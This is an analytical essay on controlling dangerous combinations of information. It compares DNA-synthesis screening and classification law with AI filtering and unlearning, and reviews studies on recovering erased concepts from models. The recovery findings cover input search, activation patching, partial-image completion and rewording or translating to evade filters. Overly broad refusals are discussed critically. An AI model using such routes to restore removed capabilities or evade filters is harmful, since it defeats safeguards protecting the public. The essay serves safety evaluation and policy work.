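Suppliers are meant to screen both the sequence and the customer. Their software looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds one, the supplier asks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work, much as a seller of a restricted precursor does. In its guidance, the US health department (HHS, 2023) starts from a list of regulated organisms and toxins but says screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Legislators have likewise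 moved from named items towards function in regulating families of chemicals.

When a customer divides an order, each supplier sees only its own part and may be unable to tell what the whole is for. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that the components of a concerning design can appear harmless when suppliers review them separately. The shopkeepers' problem could be solved with simple addition, but here there is no quantity to add up. A shared record would have to contain the sequences themselves, which are often a customer's unpublished research or a company's trade secret.

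Outside researchers have also tested suppliers and found that some fail to question orders they should. Part of the difficulty is therefore ordinary non-compliance, which a law can reduce even if it doesn't solve the problem of divided orders.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the three main options governments have: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public research money, and a duty on every supplier. As of December 2026, the United States attaches conditions to research money, while Britain has voluntary guidance and has been considering a duty on every supplier. A draft European Union law would impose that duty.

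The United States first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how an executive order later made screening a funding requirement and another in 2025 left its future uncertain. The April 2024 framework then went back for revision, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Its replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

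NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked. New machines must refuse any job that such software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

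The most interesting change for divided orders is that the companies that run the screening software must now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers already had to report suspicious orders. One screening company can serve many suppliers, and the authorities can compare reports from all of them, which partly provides a shared record. But the reports cover orders that have already been flagged, so they are better for connecting suspicious orders than for noticing a pattern among orders that looked harmless.

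Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept that checking sequences is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. They have spent years promoting DNA screening and work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports it. They want authorities to collect signs of misuse from other parts of the supply chain too, such as contract laboratories. They also accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put their effort elsewhere.

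The policy's other weakness is that privately funded laboratories and companies don't have to comply, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy points out in a report by Wang Fang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that NIST must do a lot of work quickly without assured funding. He still calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

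Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would require audits, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Large suppliers support such a law, as do the researchers and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. But neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. American rules may still have effects abroad, because foreign suppliers must meet them to sell to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that this incentive, rather than diplomacy among governments, may lead suppliers worldwide to adopt screening.

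Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In February 2026 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that his department had invited a think tank to present its study of the costs and benefits of screening (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August ministers were considering changing the law to require checks on customers, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

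The European Commission included screening of DNA orders in its proposed Biotech Act of December 2025. Few people oppose the screening rule, but a dispute about drug patents in the same act could delay it. A briefing by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, calls the act a "must-pass" bill. However, ministers split in June over longer monopolies for new medicines, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026), and The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* described the act as still under intense discussion in July.

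### False alarms, private records and honest buyers

Any system that looks for dangerous combinations among ordinary purchases will produce many false alarms, because so few buyers mean harm. Suppose a shared record covers a million customers, ten of whom have a harmful purpose. A rule flags nine of those ten and only one in a thousand of the others, which would be impressively accurate. The share of flagged customers who are dangerous is then

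$$\frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A thousand polite questions about an order may be a fair price for finding nine dangerous buyers, but a thousand police visits probably aren't. It also depends on whether the staff who read the flags still take them seriously after the first few hundred.

DNA screening has the same problem, since a dangerous organism shares many of its sequences with harmless relatives. The 2024 US framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition of concern but posed no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Exemptions spare researchers needless delay, but someone has to maintain them, and a wrong one removes a check for every customer.

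Shared records also put the privacy of people who never trigger a flag at risk. A pharmacy's book reveals that someone had a cold, but a record that joins purchases across shops can reveal an illness, a hobby or a business plan. The longer records are kept, the more there is to steal or misuse. The new DNA policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, much longer than the European and American precursor rules require. A long period makes sense for research projects that run for years, but it also leaves suppliers holding a detailed history of what thousands of laboratories were working on.

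The burden falls unevenly on honest buyers. Farmers buy large amounts of a few products at particular times of year, often from several merchants, so a cumulative limit designed for households would stop them every spring. This is a good reason to treat them as professionals, as the European rules do. Hobbyists are in a weaker position because a seller can hardly verify that a purchase is for a hobby. They also buy small amounts of products in odd combinations, such as supplies for restoring furniture and keeping an aquarium, which can look suspicious.

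Researchers usually have an institution to vouch for them, but this creates work for the institution. In Wang's report, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who welcomes the American policy, expects it to add enormously to the workload of biosafety officers. A university can lose its funding over one person's mistake, so these officers have every reason to be stricter than the policy requires, and a small laboratory may wait longer for its DNA than policymakers intended. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include screening by more than 80 per cent of suppliers, as well as low cost and little friction for legitimate customers.

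The cost to suppliers is harder to assess. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a universal duty to screen would lower the cost per order, because suppliers could share development costs and careful firms would no longer lose business to careless ones. Hopkins, who also favours binding rules, warns of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from a standard smaller competitors struggle to meet, so their support for a law is weaker evidence that it would be cheap for everyone.

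## Whether knowledge can be controlled the way ingredients are

A fact that a model may state resembles a precursor in one obvious way. It is lawful and useful by itself, but someone can combine it with other facts to do harm. A developer might therefore try to copy precursor law, by recording who asks for what and questioning customers whose requests look odd together. The case for doing so depends on four premises:

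- The harm requires an input that passes a point where someone can observe it.
- Someone can count how much of the input a person has obtained.
- Someone can tell lawful users from unlawful ones.
- The rules can keep up when people switch to a substitute.

None of these is perfectly true even of chemicals. For AI, much depends on whether the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access, or publishes the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download and run.

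### Seeing the ingredient pass

A drum of solvent is in one place at a time. It has to leave a factory, travel by road and usually change hands to reach an illegal laboratory, and a seller or an official may notice it on the way. A thief can avoid the seller, but the factory may notice that a drum is missing.

A developer that runs its own model can in some respects track what its customers obtain better than a shopkeeper can. Every question and answer passes through its computers, so it can examine a whole conversation, and a customer's earlier ones if it has kept them. But just as a shopper who buys only sugar may have flour and eggs at home, a customer may already have the other pieces of information. Ordinary knowledge is also available from sources that nobody monitors, such as library books and well-informed friends.

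The developer also needs a way to recognise the content it wants to block. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter can hardly block pictures of Spiderman unless it has learned what he looks like, so a developer who removes him from the model still has to keep information about his appearance elsewhere in the system. A filter for dangerous combinations would need some description of them, which would make the filter worth stealing.

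The developer of a downloadable model can observe only the download, and people can avoid even that by passing copies to one another. Users can then ask the model questions without sending them beyond their own machines. A seller of ingredients can count what it sells, but the developer can't count the answers people get from the model. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model can't provide system-level safeguards by itself, so the people who build products with it have to add their own. Someone with a harmful purpose has no reason to add any.

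### Counting something that is never used up

Precursor controls benefit from the fact that people use chemicals up. A producer who runs out has to buy more, which gives sellers another chance to notice. Suppose a seller overlooks a suspicious purchase nine times out of ten, and a producer has to buy once a month. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting through a year unnoticed is

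$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

Someone who needs only one answer from a model has a 0.9 probability of going unnoticed and never has to ask again. The calculation overstates the chemical seller's chance of catching a repeat buyer a little, since a shop that missed the pattern in January will probably miss it in February too. Even so, repeated purchases make a rule much easier to enforce.

An inspector can also detect a diverted drum of chemicals because the factory's stock no longer matches its records, but copying a paragraph leaves no such gap because the original is still there. The person who copied it can send the whole paragraph to a thousand others, so a limit on what one customer may learn does little if even one customer is willing to share.

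A quantity threshold, such as the 30 tonnes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, means very little for a fact. Facts don't come in small, harmless amounts, and a person learns no more by asking for one ten times than by asking once.

A developer can, however, measure how much someone uses the model by counting questions, attempts and computing time. Limiting use helps when a task takes a lot of trial and error. For example, a limit of ten rounds would have stopped the model that reinvented something like Dijkstra's method in its eleventh, though it wouldn't stop a person who needed one missing fact. People who download a model run it on their own hardware or on rented machines, and a rental company may know how long a machine ran without knowing what it was working on.

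### Telling users apart

European sellers of explosives precursors can ask whether a purchase fits the customer's trade. The question works because fairly few people need the stronger products, and most who do have a job that explains it. It would work badly for products that almost every household buys, so the law usually lets anyone buy them.

Most permitted knowledge is available to anyone who asks. People who ask how a lock works include locksmiths, novelists, children and people who have lost their keys, and they may all word the question the same way. Developers can verify customers for a narrow specialist service, such as the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for trusted users. Doing this for general knowledge would mean investigating everyone who is curious about locks. Nearly all the suspicions would be false, as they are for shops, and few people would accept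 a library that asked them to justify each book.

Nobody checks the users of a downloaded model. Bogen and colleagues mention acceptable use policies and licences among the other tools that can help, and a licence can forbid harmful uses of a published model. The developer may then have grounds to sue over such a use, but first has to find out about it.

### Keeping up with substitutes

Chemistry limits the number of good substitutes for an ingredient, and the others may be expensive or work badly. This is partly why controls can disrupt a drug market for months even when producers eventually adapt. Knowledge is much easier to replace, because a user can reword a question or ask it in another language, and a removed fact may be deducible from several different sets of other facts.

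Developers can respond faster than legislatures, since they can change a filter within a day. But users can respond faster still. In the earlier model of bans and replacements, controls cause disruption for a share *S*/(*S* + *L*) of the time. Suppose a user needs ten minutes to find a substitute (*S*) and the developer needs a day to block it (*L*). The share is then

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1{,}440} \approx 0.007$$

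which is less than 1 per cent, compared with a fifth in the example with chemicals. Speed matters only in relation to the other side's speed.

This is too pessimistic about filters that judge a request by its meaning rather than its wording. Such a filter works like a generic definition in drug law and may cover phrasings that nobody has tried yet, which makes *S* much longer. It also has the same weakness, because it blocks more honest questions as the developer widens it.

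For a downloaded model, *L* is effectively infinite. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working, so control depends almost entirely on what the developer did before releasing the original.

### Secrets made of unclassified pieces

Governments have also tried to control combinations of information directly. In the United States, officials may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items, a practice known as classification by compilation.

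The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still defines the classification rules, as the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). The clause on compilations comes from the previous order, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes. To be classified, a compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify as secret and that the individual items do not reveal. A federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, repeats the test and defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items. According to FAS, the head of the US Navy has told the service's classifiers to pay more attention to the possibility that unclassified items become classified when combined.

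The rule is hard to apply. *Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. An official must then decide whether a list of 23 silos, or 498, or 499, is secret. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, wrote this in the early 1990s under an older order. Some guidance on communications equipment had the same fault, since it classified any "substantially complete" inventory without defining the phrase.

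Quist argues that the government should not classify mere compilations at all. His main reason is what he calls the keystone principle, that nobody should be able to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If a picture is secret, at least one piece of the jigsaw must be secret too, or an adversary can collect the pieces and put them together. When a compilation seems to reveal a secret, somebody has probably left one of its parts unclassified by mistake. To avoid such mistakes, an official should assume that the reader is an expert who already has all the related unclassified information.

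Deep unlearning follows the same logic and has a similar drawback, because it removes the information for everyone. Losing a chapter of a chemistry textbook matters much more than losing a silo's location, which few outsiders need.

Quist's other argument is that unclassified items do no damage by definition, so combining them does none either, just as zeros add up to zero. This assumes that the damage from a combination equals the sum of the damage from its parts, which supporters of the compilation rule deny. The keystone principle is the better argument because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

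A 1982 court case shows how a compilation rule fails when people can divide their requests. A reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. The Army's own regulation made a single unit's ratings unclassified, but the Army argued that the full set was secret. The trial court ordered the release, partly because different people could have asked for the units one by one. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early, and an appeals court accepted its compilation argument. By then, as Quist recounts, the Army had also rewritten its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings confidential.

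Quist accepts one exception. Copying public land records onto a map is clerical work, but an expert who selects the reliable figures from a mass of data adds new information, which may be secret. The order of a list can also add information. In 1978 a court let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its study and decision papers, including the unclassified titles, because the timing might reveal how the government reacted to events. The court left open whether the public could have the unclassified titles in scrambled order. When a language model picks twelve relevant facts out of thousands and arranges them in a useful sequence, it adds information as the expert does, so even under Quist's strict rule its answer could be more sensitive than the facts in it.

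Classification by compilation offers AI developers little direct help because it generally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Some nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law that doesn't state this condition, but Quist thinks classifying information is usually futile if the government can't control its spread. In a 1987 case about a bulletin of military research titles, an appeals court wanted to know whether many of the same entries were already in a catalogue at public libraries. Most of what a general-purpose model has learned is already publicly available.

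### The mosaic theory

Classification by compilation is based on a broader idea, the "mosaic theory", that harmless pieces of information can become valuable when an adversary fits them together. American agencies use this theory to justify withholding documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

The government's case is serious. Intelligence services do work this way, and an appeals court in 1978 compared their work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". The director of the FBI described a test called Operation Mosaic in a 1982 article about harmless-looking information released under the act, and Judge Williams recounts the test in a later opinion. An agency may also have seen pieces that a judge has not, and it can't always explain why one piece matters without revealing what the pieces show together. Courts have generally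 deferred heavily to agencies in national security cases, according to the Department of Justice.

David Pozen, then a law student, criticised the courts' approach in a 2005 Yale Law Journal note. In the abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. They had used it more aggressively since the September 2001 attacks. Pozen wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely.

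He gave two examples in an interview with WNYC Studios. After the attacks, the government closed a category of deportation hearings to the press and public because details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this reasoning for the whole category without considering each hearing separately, and remarked that it could not see the mosaic itself. In the second example, a reporter asked for statistics on how often the FBI had used its power to delay telling people about a search. The government argued that the figures would help adversaries adapt, but the judge examined that claim, found it weak and ordered the release. At the time, it was the only freedom-of-information case in which the mosaic argument had failed.

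Pozen told WNYC Studios that the mosaic argument has no natural limit, because almost any information can become more dangerous in some context. He thought courts should still give weight to an agency's expertise but reject claims of unrealistic threats. Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually use it to argue for doing something, such as keeping a document secret.

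Outsiders also find it hard to check how agencies use the theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (Justia, 2019), an appeals court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained its response to a request for its own records about the theory. Challenges to secrecy can also take a long time. ISOO reports that the panel that hears final declassification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Those cases cover all kinds of classification, so they don't measure how often agencies misuse compilations.

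An AI developer makes a mosaic argument when it refuses a harmless question because the answer might complete some dangerous design. The developer may be right, but the user can't refute the claim, and explaining which design the developer has in mind may reveal more than the answer would. Without some limit, the argument would justify refusing most questions about chemistry and many about cooking.

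### A budget for harmless answers

Personal data pose a similar problem. The Department of Justice describes a case in which employees gave a labour agency statements about their employer's conduct. The trial court thought it was enough to withhold names, addresses and telephone numbers. An appeals court disagreed, because the statements concerned so few incidents and people that the rest of the text could still compromise the employees' privacy.

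Differential privacy replaces that kind of judgement with a number. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any member. Suppose a swimming club with 500 members tells a researcher that 37 of them have diabetes. The researcher then asks how many members other than Susan have it, and the club answers 36. Each total is harmless alone, but together they reveal that Susan has diabetes.

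The club could try to spot such pairs of questions and refuse the second one, but it would miss some. Under differential privacy, it adds a random error to every answer instead. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of the club's records that differ in one person's entry, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the answer. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

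$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A small *ε* means the answers would look much the same whatever Susan's entry contained. When *ε* is 0.1, changing her entry can make any answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. For a simple count, the club can do this by adding a random error whose average size is 1/*ε*, or 10. The club might report 44 the first time and 29 the second, and the difference would reveal almost nothing about Susan.

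A patient researcher could repeat the question many times and average the errors away. The basic composition rule limits this. If a series of answers has privacy losses *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and so on up to *ε*ₖ, then the whole series has a loss of at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

The losses add because each answer multiplies the ratio of probabilities by at most *e* to the power of its own *ε*, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Ten answers at 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of 1. Suppose the researcher initially thinks Susan has a 50 per cent chance of having diabetes. Her entry can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent after one answer and about 73 per cent after all ten. If the club has set its budget at 1, it then has to stop answering.

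It could also make the budget last longer by giving 100 answers at 0.01 each. But the average error would rise to 100, which would make the answers nearly useless in a club of 500. A national statistics office can tolerate that error much more easily because it counts millions of people.

Simple addition gives a worst-case total, which is 10 for 1,000 answers at 0.01 each. A more advanced composition rule puts the total at about 1.8, provided the data owner accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

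Unlike the methods of the Army and the shopkeepers, these rules hold even if the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and whatever else the researcher knows. To stop people from pooling their answers, the club only has to count everyone's questions against the same budget. But the club can't control what others publish. If Susan's doctor also releases statistics that include her, the two losses add up, and the club and the doctor may not know about each other.

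### Why a dangerous ability has no such budget

A developer who wants to give each answer a danger score, and stop when a customer's total reaches 1, can't get that score from differential privacy. Differential privacy is designed to hide whatever depends on one person's record and let general patterns through. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Susan smokes learns something about her health. Differential privacy permits this because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her data. A dangerous ability usually consists of general patterns like this one.

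Training a model with differential privacy can help stop it from repeating one person's medical record, but does little to stop it from learning information that appears in many documents. If *ε* is 0.1 for each document, it is 10 for a fact that appears in 100 documents. Including those documents in training could then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

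The danger of several answers also doesn't add up the way privacy loss does. A baker may need both the ingredient list and the oven temperature to make a cake, and have no use for either alone. One could still apply a budget of 1 by assigning each piece a value high enough that a complete set exceeds it. With 20 pieces in a set, the values would have to average slightly more than 0.05.

Suppose every piece counts equally against a customer's budget. A student who asks for one piece from each of 20 unrelated sets would run out of budget without coming close to completing any set. Somebody who found five pieces in a library could request the other 15, which would use about 0.75 of budget, and complete the set well within the limit. The budget would stop the wrong person because it doesn't depend on what the pieces are for or what the customer already has.

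Adding random errors doesn't carry over well either. A researcher can still use a count that is off by ten, but an oven temperature with a random error of 100 degrees is useless even to the honest baker.

None of this rules out a measure. Somebody has listed every fact and rule about the invented family, so a computer can check exactly whether the released facts imply a secret one. A developer could perhaps do something similar in another small, closed subject. Nobody has such a list for a broad ability like breaking into computers, and the answer would also depend on the asker's skill.

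### What survives of the comparison

Precursor law's way of deciding what to control carries over to knowledge better than the rest of it does. Legislators weigh how dangerous a substance is against how many people need it, and a developer can do the same with knowledge before training a model or publishing it. Precise, dangerous information that few people need resembles a substance with almost no lawful trade. Removing it does little harm, and the filtering results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a model can't easily rebuild some of it from general science. The same test rules out removing common knowledge because many people need it, however dangerous some combination of it might be.

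Checks on customers carry over to a model that its developer runs, but not to downloaded weights. They work best for specialised services, where the developer has something to verify, and for long projects, where it has many chances to notice misuse. They provide much less protection against a person who needs one ordinary answer.

Physical ingredients also remain as controllable as before. Someone who has worked out how to make something dangerous still has to get the materials, which exist in one place, can be measured, and get used up. Controls on materials therefore become more valuable if models make it easier to combine knowledge. They offer no protection against harms that require only a computer, such as breaking into someone's network, because the attacker may have nothing left to buy.

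## Testing whether a removed output can be put together again

A developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model has to convince other people that it is gone. The usual evidence is that the model no longer repeats the examples in the forget set. Barez and colleagues consider this too weak for safety, since a model may be unable to repeat a text but still able to work out what the text explained. They propose three further checks:

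- whether the model can rebuild a removed ability by indirect means
- whether the knowledge it keeps can combine to recreate the ability
- whether the removal withstands deliberate attempts to recover the ability

Indirect rebuilding and combination overlap considerably. Barez and colleagues' example of indirect rebuilding is a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts, which is also a case of combination. They add that most measurements take place immediately after unlearning and so show little about how the model behaves in longer use.

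### Which test supports which claim

"Removed" can mean several things, so a developer needs to decide what it is claiming before it chooses a test.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The model rarely gives the output when someone asks for it by name | Descriptions, inference and later training |
| Recall through related facts | The model rarely reaches the output from the facts it keeps | Inferences the testers missed, or that a person could make alone |
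| Unseen members of the same theme | The removal extends beyond the developer's own examples | Members unlike those in the test |
| Quality of the permitted components | The removal did little harm to what should stay | Whether the output can return |
| Comparison with a model that never had the material | The removal worked about as well as leaving the material out | Whether even that prevents the output |

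Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a request names the erased concept or only describes it. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods for image generators on 206 concepts, scoring each method by the percentage of images that did not show the erased concept. On everyday objects, the method MACE scored 98.6% when the request named the object but only 70.5% when it described the object at length without naming it.

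Even the 70.5 per cent figure overstates the method's effect, because the original generator often misunderstood long descriptions and left the object out of 23.2 per cent of images before any erasure. MACE therefore reduced the share of images showing the object from 76.8 to 29.5 per cent, a fall of about 62 per cent. When the object was named, the share fell by more than 98 per cent, from 94.3 to 1.4 per cent.

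The problem is clearer with celebrities. The unedited generator scored 92.5 on long descriptions of them because it could rarely draw the right person from a description. Most of each erasure method's score therefore reflects that inability rather than the erasure. A test of removal is informative only if the original model could produce the output.

Tests on unseen members of a theme work best when someone other than the developer writes them, but COGFD's developers wrote their own. Tests of permitted components should focus on those similar to the target. MACE still drew 91.6 per cent of randomly chosen other objects correctly, but only 79.4 per cent of objects similar to the erased one, such as motorbikes when bicycles had been erased.

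Developers can save money by using small models for the comparison with a model that was never trained on the removed material. But small models are usually worse at combining what they have learned, so their results may understate how much a large model would reconstruct without it.

### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

An image generator draws a coherent picture even when its prompt is a string of random letters, so a coherent picture with no dog in it is poor evidence that the generator has lost its knowledge of dogs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, in which the edited model steers away from a concept when prompted for it but keeps the knowledge, from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any means.

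They erased ten objects, such as parachutes and churches, and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used four families of tests:

- searching automatically for inputs that bring the concept back
- giving the model part of a picture to complete
- adding randomness while the model generates an image
- observing what the model draws instead as the erasure gets stronger

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives recognition of unrelated concepts, where higher is better. STEREO and RECE are methods designed to also find and remove ways the concept could return.

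| Method | Plain request | Input search 1 | Input search 2 | Picture begun by original model | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
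| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All six methods look successful when tested with a plain request. RECE also looks fairly strong against one of the input searches but very weak against the other. STEREO withstood both searches, but when it finished pictures that the original model had begun, the erased concept appeared in about a fifth of them. Gradient ascent did well on every test but did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

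Some of these tests make it easy to conclude that knowledge survived. The original model completed ten of the 50 steps before the second model took over, and early steps determine the main structure of an image. A generator never trained on images of parachutes might be able to finish one from there, but Lu and colleagues don't report testing such a generator. In the test with added randomness, they kept the best of several images, which raises the success rate.

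They also found that gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to replace a concept with the same substitute each time, while ESD produced more varied pictures. They take a consistent substitute as a sign that the concept was destroyed and varied pictures as a sign that the model avoids it, but concede that a model that avoids a concept may also settle on one substitute. Several methods appeared to destroy the concept under some tests and to avoid it under others.

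A developer can hardly destroy a model's ability to produce a harmful combination, because the model has to keep the components. The developer can at most train the model to avoid combining them, so it should expect a determined tester to find exceptions.

### Audits that go beyond the output

Several recent audits examine a model's internal representations or the influence of its training data. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of language models after unlearning. The classifier could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set, even when unlearning appeared successful by the usual measures. They call this shallow unlearning.

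To measure how much remains, they split the information in the original model into a part that unlearning removed and a part that the unlearned model still shares:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{residual}}$$

Here *Y* is whether a text belongs to the forget set, and *B* is the original model's representation of the text. If half of the texts are in the forget set, knowing *Y* with certainty takes one bit of information. Suppose *B* contains 0.9 bits of information about *Y*, and the unlearned model still shares 0.7 of them. Then unlearning has removed only 0.2 bits.

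Goel and colleagues estimate a lower limit for the residual part, so a low value doesn't prove that removal is complete, though a high value is good evidence that it is incomplete. The measure concerns whether a text was in the forget set, and a model can contain a trace of that without being able to state the facts in the text. However, higher residual values did go with greater vulnerability to reconstruction attempts.

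Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, took image generators from which concepts had been erased and altered their internal activity using patterns from the original model. Many objects came back, but most painting styles and copyrighted characters did not. Cats erased with UCE reappeared in 76 per cent of test images, but in none when the researchers used random patterns instead. Some of the recovered images showed only a texture or a body part. The original model's patterns may have supplied the concept rather than uncovered it, and each published figure is the better result from two settings. Shi and colleagues caution that when a concept does not return, the result applies only to the pattern and strength they tried.

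An auditor can disprove a claim of removal much more easily than prove one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) calculate a lower limit for *ε*, which measures how far the unlearned model differs from one trained without the data. If a developer claims that *ε* is at most 1 and the auditor shows that it is at least 3, the claim is false. If the auditor can show only that it is at least 0.2, the claim could still be false, because the true value may be above 1. Methods with mathematical guarantees held up in this audit, while several common methods without them did badly, including gradient ascent on the forget set, which looked the most thorough in Lu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer could easily have chosen the test that made its method look better.

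A weak audit makes any removal look successful. *SMI* (2026) warns that people may mistake a failure to detect forgotten data for actual forgetting. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), the usual measures leave the person who requested deletion with nothing to verify. None of the eleven existing methods it examines combined good forgetting, good retention, privacy and a verifiable result. It proposes training the model to carry a signal that an auditor can detect. The signal may show that the developer acted on a request, but because it was added deliberately, it is little evidence of what the model can do by combining its remaining knowledge.

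There seems to be no official standard for such audits. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes the removal of unwanted capabilities in its definition of *machine unlearning*. But NIST's general standard for testing AI was only an outline when consultation on it closed in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology standard on AI testing*. The 2026 audits mostly look for traces of particular data or concepts, so a developer that passed all of them would still need a separate test for recombination.

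### Reading a scorecard

Suppose a developer makes a model forget 100 facts about invented families. The model then gives 5 per cent of the facts when asked directly and 60 per cent through related facts. It still answers 95 per cent of questions about the permitted components correctly.

| Claim | Does the scorecard support it? |
|---|---|
| The model seldom states the removed facts in reply to direct questions | Yes |
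| Most of the permitted knowledge survived | Yes, for the components in the test |
| Users can no longer get the removed facts from the model | No, since 60 per cent came back |
| The model's parameters still hold the removed facts themselves | Unclear without a comparison |

The test lacks a comparison with a model that never trained on the 100 facts. If that model also recovers 55 per cent of them through related facts, the developer has come close to the gold standard, and most of what the unlearned model still recovers is ordinary inference. If it recovers only 10 per cent, the unlearned model has probably kept much of the forgotten material. In either case, the developer has failed if it wanted to keep the facts from users.

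The 95 per cent for components is welcome, but it probably helps to explain the 60 per cent, because the components include the premises for the deductions. An average would hide this, since forgetting scores of 95 and 40 and a component score of 95 average about 77, which seems respectable. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in the family experiment by reporting recall and accuracy separately.

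### What zero failures prove

Suppose a tester tries 495 times to get a removed theme from an image generator, and it never appears. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁵. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time comes from

$$(1-p)^{495} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.006$$

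The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A rate of 0.6 per cent sounds low, but a persistent user can try many times. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, give the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts as

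$$1-(1-r)^n$$

where *r* is the chance of success in each attempt. With *r* at 0.6 per cent and *n* at 495, the result is about 95 per cent. So a clean test of 495 trials cannot rule out that the next person to make 495 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If each attempt takes ten seconds, that person needs less than an hour and a half. Creţu and colleagues suggest judging a defence by the time a determined person would need, including any time spent changing the model, and mention 20 years as a possible target.

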